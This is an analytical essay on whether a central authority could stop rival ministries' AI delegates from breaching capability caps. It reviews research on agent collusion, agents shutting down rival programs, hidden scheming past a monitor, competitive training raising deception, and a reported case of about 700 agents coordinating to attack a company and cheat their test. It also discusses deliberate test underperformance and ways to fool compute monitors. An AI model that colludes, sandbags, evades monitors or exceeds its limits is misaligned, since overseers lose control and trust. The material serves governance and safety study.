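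Some present-day models do behave roughly like this. Kundu and colleagues had nine of them play a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Among the others, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, so we should expect less of it in a regime with a dozen ministries. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, also found that models cooperated significantly more or less, depending on the setting, when told they were playing against themselves.

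The centre would welcome this reasoning when it stops an upgrade. But if Transport's delegate discovers that Energy's has upgraded, it may say nothing because it expects each of them to treat the other's breaches the same way. Collusion could also undo Niskanen's remedy for bloated budgets, which works only if rival bureaus are willing to undercut each other.

Sellers' AI agents have shown this kind of restraint in the laboratory. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the same language model set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. When two agents both aimed for long-run profit, prices settled about 22% above the competitive level. The excess fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices. With five sellers it was only 3%. We can infer little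 about ministries from these percentages, because ministries face a centre that can question them and change the rules.

A centre that gives its ministries delegates of unequal ability may still fail to prevent collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the larger model led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

Giving each ministry a different kind of AI might work better. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a simpler learning program, prices stayed close to the competitive level, apparently because the program couldn't interpret the language model's cooperative signals. But delegates that can't collude also can't rely on each other to hold back from upgrading. If b falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the upgrade game, the average effect of an upgrade on Energy's delegate changes from a loss of 3.5 to a gain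 of 2.5. Using different AIs would therefore make the ministries more likely to commit breaches as well as to report each other's.

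## How do today's AI agents behave when they compete under one operator?

Nobody has tested AI delegates of rival ministries under one ruler, but researchers have watched current AI agents compete for computer memory, customers and money. In these tests, the operator, meaning whoever runs the agents, stands in for the ruler.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 large language models simulated jobs in sealed-off computer environments. It used 20 scenarios with 20 versions of each, so every model was tested on 400 cases. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out a specified harmful act and a second AI model monitoring it didn't detect the act. The failure rates leave out every agent the monitor caught, so they understate how often agents carried out the harmful act.

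### Undermining a rival

Five of the scenarios covered "malicious competition", in which an agent undermines others to gain an advantage. In one, an agent has to process a large file on a server that is running out of memory, and another program is using some of that memory. The agent could redesign its own work to use less memory. It fails if it shuts the other program down and the monitor accepts this as routine. In another, the agent and an older program share a data service that limits requests per minute, and the agent can use up the whole allowance.

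Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed 48% of the malicious competition cases, compared with 32% of all 400 cases. It failed only 22% of the cases in scenarios where an agent needed another agent's help to get around a restriction. The remaining ten scenarios covered covert scheming and "autonomous misevolution", in which an agent extends its own capabilities past what anyone authorised. Based on the other figures, Qwen failed an average of about 29% of the cases in these ten.

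Misevolution is the closest of the four categories to a forbidden upgrade. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 prepared to retrain a copy of a model on harmful material and presented the job as ordinary maintenance. But the simulated user had asked it to prepare a training run, and its instructions gave it supreme authority over the future of intelligence. It was partly following orders, as a delegate would be if its minister wanted the upgrade. None of the five misevolution scenarios includes a competitor, so they can't show whether rivalry makes an agent more likely to upgrade.

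Huang and colleagues wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour. In the memory case, the agent's instructions listed shutting others down among the usual ways of competing for resources, and called the compliance rules obsolete. The 48% failure rate therefore reflects strong encouragement, and the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. The 100 competition cases are also closer to five, because they consist of five scenarios with 20 versions each, and the versions differ only in surface details. Qwen could have reached 48% by failing every case in two scenarios and only 8 of the 60 in the other three. The rival was usually a simple background program that couldn't retaliate, whereas the energy ministry's delegate would face another delegate about as capable as itself.

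Failure rates differed a good deal between models. GPT-5.2 had fairly low rates, while Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to fail despite similar capabilities. Huang and colleagues also tested each model separately for its motives, its capability and its ability to escape monitoring, then multiplied the three scores together. The product correlated strongly with the models' average failure rates (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but less strongly within malicious competition (0.55).

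A capability cap limits only one of those three factors. A centre could enforce its cap perfectly and still have badly behaved delegates if its ministries picked the wrong model. Some upgrades may also change more than capability. When Huang and colleagues let Qwen models reason at length before answering, the models' scores for bad motives were 18% to 33% higher than when they answered without that reasoning. A ministry might be able to switch on longer reasoning without retraining the model, and then claim to have obeyed a cap on training.

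When Huang and colleagues told the monitor which of Qwen's habits to watch for, its failure rate on malicious competition fell from 48% to 37%. But its failure rate across all 400 cases fell only from 32% to 30%, so failures in the misevolution and scheming scenarios must have risen, from about 29% to about 33%. A rise that small could be chance. If it is real, auditors looking for sabotage between ministries might be slightly worse at spotting an upgrade.

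### Competing for an audience

A ministry that wins the ruler's approval with one petition will probably write the next one the same way. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined what this kind of learning does to a language model. El and Zou had two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, with explicit instructions to stay truthful. Another AI model simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions.

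Most of the trained models won more often and misled people more often. Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time, and the share misrepresenting the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in two models, and the rate rose in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts won slightly more often.

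The paper's summary gives the largest increase as 188.6%, but that is only three extra posts in every hundred. The gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Some of the dishonesty may have come from the extra training itself rather than from competition. With one training method, Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often than before, yet misrepresentation still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. El and Zou mainly compared the trained models with the originals. Comparing them with copies trained on randomly chosen pitches would have helped separate the two causes.

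A minister could unintentionally make a delegate dishonest this way by retraining it on the petitions that worked. But the models in this experiment broke a rule about honesty and had no chance to break a limit on their own capability. They were also tiny by current standards. A more capable model might follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably, or make misleading claims that are harder to catch.

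### What does a stronger delegate win?

The earlier upgrade game assumed that a delegate twice as capable as its rival would win two thirds of the contested budget. Experiments in which AI agents negotiate with each other give a rough idea of how much a stronger agent wins in practice.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude beforehand what they wanted to sell or buy. The agents then bargained without further human involvement. Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two of the runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best at the time.

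Opus, the better agent, sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices. This suggests that a minister can't make up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain harder.

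An advantage of 13% is much smaller than the one in the upgrade game, where a lone upgrade raises a ministry's budget of 45 by a third. If the upgrade raised the budget by only 13%, the ministry would gain about 6, or about 1 after paying 5 for the upgrade. A fine of 45 would then deter it even if the centre caught only one breach in forty. But two rival delegates might differ more than Opus and Haiku do, and Anthropic didn't try to make its market especially competitive.

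People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Ministries would track their deals more closely than someone selling an old bike, but if Transport can't tell that it is getting worse deals, it won't retaliate against Energy's upgrade.

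Other studies disagree about how much the choice of model matters. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business for a year and bargain with scripted suppliers. Accepting every opening offer would have scored 0.50, and always getting the supplier's lowest possible price would have scored 1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.596. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, whether buying or selling. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a link between size and negotiating performance only among Google's Gemini models, with no consistent link across all the models tested. So a minister who broke the cap to get a larger model might not get a better negotiator.

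The reward for an upgrade may also depend on whether a ministry is making a request or receiving one. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports 1,049 games in which one agent asked for something that another held, with every agent taking both roles. It attributes the outcome mainly to the agent that receives the request, and cites an earlier game in which every model was better at resisting persuasion than at persuading. This is encouraging for the centre, which holds the budget. If the centre uses a capable AI system of its own to judge requests, Energy may gain little from a delegate that writes better ones. But Energy could still benefit from a delegate that is harder to bargain with, because it holds things that Transport needs, such as electricity for the railways.

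In all of these studies, the researchers chose the model for each side. None let the competitors decide whether to pay for a stronger model than the rules allowed, see what their rivals had done, and then decide again over many rounds. An experiment that did so would test the claim much more directly. It could divide the budget by relative performance in half of the runs and fix each competitor's share in advance in the others. If the competitors broke the limit just as often with fixed budgets, rivalry would not be the cause.

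### Sharing a resource

An agent that won't overuse a shared resource might also hold back from an upgrade that leaves everyone worse off. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), five AI agents fish the same lake. The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. If each agent catches 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each catches 15, the remaining 25 grow back to only 50.

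Most of the models ruined the lake. Across this and two similar games, even the best model kept the resource going to the end in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when a prompt told them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to poor reasoning about long-term effects. Newer models may well be better at this, but better reasoning alone wouldn't stop the race in the upgrade game, because that game is a prisoner's dilemma.

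Agents can also be accommodating if nobody tells them to push. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had two agents arrange a meeting when they preferred different times. In ordinary runs, the first agent gave up its preferred time in nearly every case, and the two settled on one acceptable to both. It gave up that time in only 19–38% of runs when it used persuasion, and in 1–3% when it used coercion. Many of the persuasion and coercion runs ended without a meeting, and in all 2,062 runs without one, the first agent had held out for its preferred time to the end. A regime's delegates could therefore compromise easily at first and stop doing so once ministers told them to press harder.

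Copies of one model can also receive incompatible orders. In a test for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies worked on a shared system and didn't know about each other at first. Behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the test. But the four-hour trials were too short to show whether delegates would learn to hold back over years of budget rounds, and no copy could replace itself with a more capable model to get its way.

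### Cooperation against the operator

The largest known case of AI agents acting together against their operator's limits involved no rivalry. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

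OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, which gave them a common interest in cheating. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the rest. Others recruited volunteers for these experiments, often agents with little of their working budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but wanted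 to help the group.

These sacrifices look a little like those in Shulman's superorganism. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI model. But the other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they cooperated too, so a shared origin can't be the whole explanation.

The way the test rewarded agents may have mattered as much. Each agent had its own task to pass, and one agent's success doesn't seem to have lowered another's score. A centre that rewards each ministry for meeting a fixed target would create similar incentives, leaving the ministries' AI delegates free to help each other cheat. If OpenAI had rewarded only the best tenth of its agents, each agent would have had some reason to keep its discoveries to itself, or even to report the others.

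Although the agents ignored the limits that OpenAI had set, they showed some restraint towards each other. They developed conventions for claiming jobs and for telling each other to wait or stop, so that they wouldn't damage the tools they shared. These conventions didn't always work, and the agents sometimes came into conflict.

The incident can't show how often agents would do this. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the message board, and METR studied only those that did. Its three investigators had six days on site and more material than anyone could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents made errors, and METR took a while to catch some of them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any omission that matters to its conclusions.

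The incident is poor evidence for a race between ministries, because no agent in it was trying to get ahead of a rival. But it does show a weakness in capability caps. METR found that the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. A centre that tests each delegate separately could therefore find every one within the cap even though, as a group, their abilities are far above it.

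## Could the centre detect and stop forbidden upgrades?

Capability is hard to measure directly, so the centre would probably cap a proxy for it instead. Whichever proxy it chose, a ministry could still improve its AI delegate in some other way.

| The cap limits | What the centre measures | What a ministry can still improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Calculations used to build the delegate's model | Algorithms, data, tools, time spent reasoning, number of copies |
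| **Computing power in use** | Calculations the delegate performs each day | How much the delegate achieves with each calculation |
| **Number of copies** | How many run at once | The skill and speed of each copy |
| **Tools and access** | Which programs, data and machines the delegate can reach | Its skill with permitted tools |
| **Test scores** | Performance on chosen tasks | Skills outside the test, and work in groups |

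Most existing rules are based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that such rules don't cover the computing power a model uses once it is running. A capability that normally takes 10²⁶ training calculations might need only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or try many answers. But according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), many of these techniques stop helping after a point, so an old model given 100,000 times its usual computing power might be unable to use most of it.

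The centre could limit all five things. Ministries would then need permission for almost any improvement, including harmless ones, and inspectors would have five rules to check.

### How a compute limit erodes

Better algorithms and data let a ministry train a more capable delegate with the same computing power. If they cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years a fixed limit allows results that would have taken 9 times as much at the start, or 36 times as much if they cut it to a sixth each year.

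Nobody knows the real rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year, meaning a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of 38 AI tests on a single scale and gives a central estimate of 6. But its estimates range from 1, which would mean no erosion of the limit, to 50, which would multiply the limit's effective size by 2,500 in two years.

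Other recent estimates are higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, guesses about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports 16 to 60 times a year, depending on the method. MIRI expects about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. It measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls. That is probably the right measure for a capped ministry, which wants a delegate that others already know how to build. These estimates aren't independent, because MIRI used Epoch's figures for training compute.

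Erosion could be slower in a singleton. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. In Ho's example, a newer kind of model was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A ministry that can't make its training runs bigger would miss these larger gains. However, the paper extrapolated a very long way from small experiments.

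The centre could also restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes pairing limits on training with a ban on research that would make the agreement harder to verify. A singleton could try the same, but its ministries would have an innocent reason to study efficiency because they want to spend less on electricity.

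The centre could also lower the limit every year, but it would have to guess how fast algorithms are improving. If it cuts the limit to a third each year while algorithms become 6 times as efficient, effective computing power still doubles annually and is 32 times higher after five years. Limits on the computing power used to run models have the same problem, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make running a model about 3 times as efficient each year.

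Ministries can also copy better models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. Ho mentions an early distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using about 3% of the training compute. If the centre keeps a more capable AI for itself and lets the energy ministry consult it, the ministry could save the answers and train its own delegate on them.

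### Testing the delegates

The centre could avoid this erosion by testing what delegates can do, regardless of what went into building them. One of the best-known measures is METR's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The centre could, for example, forbid any delegate with a horizon above eight hours.

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded task set as "nearly saturated". In May, METR warned on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that METR has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in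 both directions. A delegate with a measured horizon of eight hours might therefore have a true horizon of four or sixteen, so a ministry could double its delegate's horizon without clearly failing the test.

The ministry could also argue about the statistics. METR found that reasonable alternative ways of fitting its data lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, enough to bring a forbidden 12-hour horizon down to a permitted 7.8 hours. METR (2026) also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a software test might be a poor measure of a delegate that runs railways.

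These problems are worst for the most capable models. The tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR could test a one-hour cap much more reliably than a 20-hour one. Even with a low cap, a delegate could still fail the test on purpose because its ministry wanted it to look weak. The centre would then have to notice that the delegate did better at work than in the test.

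### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies, partly to avoid an expensive race to build battleships. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The reference publisher EBSCO gives the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

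The limit worked on the ships it covered. The countries scrapped many battleships, and Pen and Sword Books' *Warships After Washington* says the treaty effectively banned new ones for a decade. But competition moved to other ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a country could build. The first two classes of American cruiser built under the treaty displaced just under 10,000 tons, and according to StMU Research Scholars, the maximum had become the minimum.

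The treaty also left ample room for aircraft carriers. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) explains that most countries had nearly filled their battleship allowance but had hardly used their carrier allowance. Each could also convert two existing capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the normal limit of 27,000. Carriers already in service or under construction were exempt as "experimental". The United States completed the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as carriers. Somogyi and Blanton think these clauses did a lot to encourage carrier building and the carrier's later dominance at sea.

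Closing the gaps took years. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed because France and Italy stayed away and the others couldn't agree on how to divide the smaller ships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the treaty's size limit for destroyers stopped countries from building larger ships and calling them destroyers. Four years later Japan announced that it would not renew the treaty.

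The treaty bound separate states that feared each other, so it can't show how badly ministries would want to get around a cap. It is better evidence of how they would do it, by improving whatever the cap doesn't cover. A centre could enforce its limits more easily than the naval powers did. It could close a loophole as soon as it noticed one, without asking Energy and Transport to agree, and neither ministry could withdraw from the rules as Japan did.

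### Checking chips the centre owns

Most research on checking how people use AI chips is about treaties, under which inspectors must inspect a rival's data centres without learning its secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They think states could eventually be confident of catching violations, but that an operator could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make much more progress.

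A centre that owns every chip and data centre has a much easier job. It can inspect a delegate or reset it to an earlier state whenever it likes, without exposing secrets to outsiders. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones treaties need most are the least ready. For instance, chips that reliably count their own calculations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. But cloud companies already keep usage and billing records that would be useful to inspectors. Their main weakness is that each company's records cover only its own machines, which wouldn't matter if the centre owned every machine.

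The centre could go further and run the delegates itself, so that ministries only send them requests. *Beyond Training* distinguishes the organisation that runs a model from the people who use it. The operator can lie about which model it is running, and Ansari assessed 20 methods for overseeing running models and judged none adequate against an operator with a state's resources. A ministry that only sends requests can't secretly swap the model, although it can still try to get more capability out of it.

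Some ministries would need their own machines, for example to keep the grid running if the connection to the centre failed, and sensors might help the centre monitor these. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current sensor to one AI chip's power supply and recorded the current during permitted work. A monitor then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of forbidden training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It needed no examples of forbidden training, whereas an earlier detector that learned from examples caught only 43% of one disguised kind of training it hadn't seen.

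This is an impressive result, but Kimpson used a single chip and a very small model, and didn't test whether an operator could fool the monitor by adjusting the disguise. The hidden work was also training in every test, so a ministry that replaced its delegate with a better model trained elsewhere might be harder to catch.

If the false alarm rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore most of them and look for many chips raising the alarm together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms make small clusters more useful and that developers can combine several for one large job. Inspectors would therefore have to watch more hardware over time.

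Recording data traffic could catch some of what other methods miss. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The device wouldn't directly stop Energy from training a secret delegate there, but it would make it harder for Energy to move the delegate elsewhere unnoticed.

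### Where inspection could go wrong

Kimpson's monitor depends on an accurate recording of permitted work, and the ministry knows that work much better than the inspectors do. Kimpson added 18 five-second recordings of forbidden training, about 5% of the total, to the 340 that set the monitor's alarm level. The monitor then missed all the training in one of the hidden runs it had previously caught, and it raised no false alarms that might have made an inspector suspicious. Energy could do the same by running some forbidden training while inspectors recorded a normal winter's work.

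The centre has a similar problem when Energy says that its permitted delegate can't handle the winter grid. The centre could give a fresh copy of the same delegate last winter's data and see whether it prevents blackouts. Energy might object, perhaps correctly, that this winter will be different.

Inspectors also have interests of their own. They would probably ask for AI at least as capable as any system they might have to catch, and the centre would find it hard to refuse. The inspectorate could then have the best AI in the regime and access to every ministry's secrets. The Ming emperors set up new agencies to watch the old ones, which gave them more rival agencies to manage. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

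Enforcement also depends on how the centre funds and judges its inspectors. If their budget grows with the number of breaches they find, they have little reason to want breaches to stop. But if the centre judges them by how few breaches occur, they have a reason not to look very hard.

Even honest inspectors couldn't stop exemptions from piling up. Suppose a regime has 12 ministries, and each one without an exemption has a 5% chance per year of getting one for a good reason. If exemptions are permanent, about five ministries will have one after 10 years, and nine or ten will after 30. If every exemption expires after two years, only about one ministry will have one at any given time. Expiry dates therefore help a lot, provided the centre enforces them. Enforcement gets harder once a ministry has reorganised its work around the better delegate, because taking it away could cause the blackout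 that the exemption was meant to prevent.

### What the remedies cost

Random audits let ministries keep their own delegates. In the upgrade game, a fine of 45 deters a breach if the centre catches more than 2 in 9 breaches. If an audit has an 80% chance of finding a breach, the centre would have to audit 28% of delegates each year. METR says that one of its evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, so a regime with 1,000 delegates could need 280 to 560 weeks of testing a year, or six to eleven teams working full time. A world government could easily afford this, but the power it would have to give the inspectors is a bigger problem than the expense.

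Equal budgets would weaken the reward for good work as well as the race to upgrade, but they are even easier to enforce than audits because the centre only has to check its own payments.

The centre could also rotate delegates between ministries. Suppose Energy buys its delegate an upgrade that costs 40, lasts five years, and gives whichever ministry has the delegate 15 a year from its rival's budget. If Energy keeps the delegate, it gains 75 and comes out 35 ahead. If Energy and Transport swap delegates every year, Energy gains 45 over the three years it has the upgraded one and loses 30 over the two years Transport has it. After paying for the upgrade, Energy is 25 worse off. Transport's staff might also notice the upgrade and report it. But rotation wouldn't stop a cheap upgrade that pays for itself within a year, and it would repeatedly separate delegates from the work they know best.

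*Pooled* delegates belong to the centre, which lends them to ministries as needed. This may save computing power. If Energy needs 100 units in winter and 40 in summer, and Transport needs the reverse, separate systems require 200 units but a shared pool needs only 140. Ministries would have to wait when the pool was busy, though, so they would compete for priority, and whoever managed the queue would become very powerful.

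If all ministries used the same model, inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of each ministry's model with that of the approved version, which is much easier than testing what the model can do. They would still have to check what tools and instructions each ministry gives the model and how many copies it runs. The main drawbacks are that the model would suit some jobs badly and that a hidden fault could affect every ministry at once. Delegates built on the same model may also collude more easily.

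A common model also keeps a ministry from gaining an advantage over its rivals by asking for an upgrade. If the centre approves Energy's request, Transport gets the better model too, and the budget stays evenly split. Energy therefore has no reason to ask unless the new model would help it do better work. If both ministries think it would, they may ask together, and the centre would then have to decide whether to raise the cap for the whole regime.
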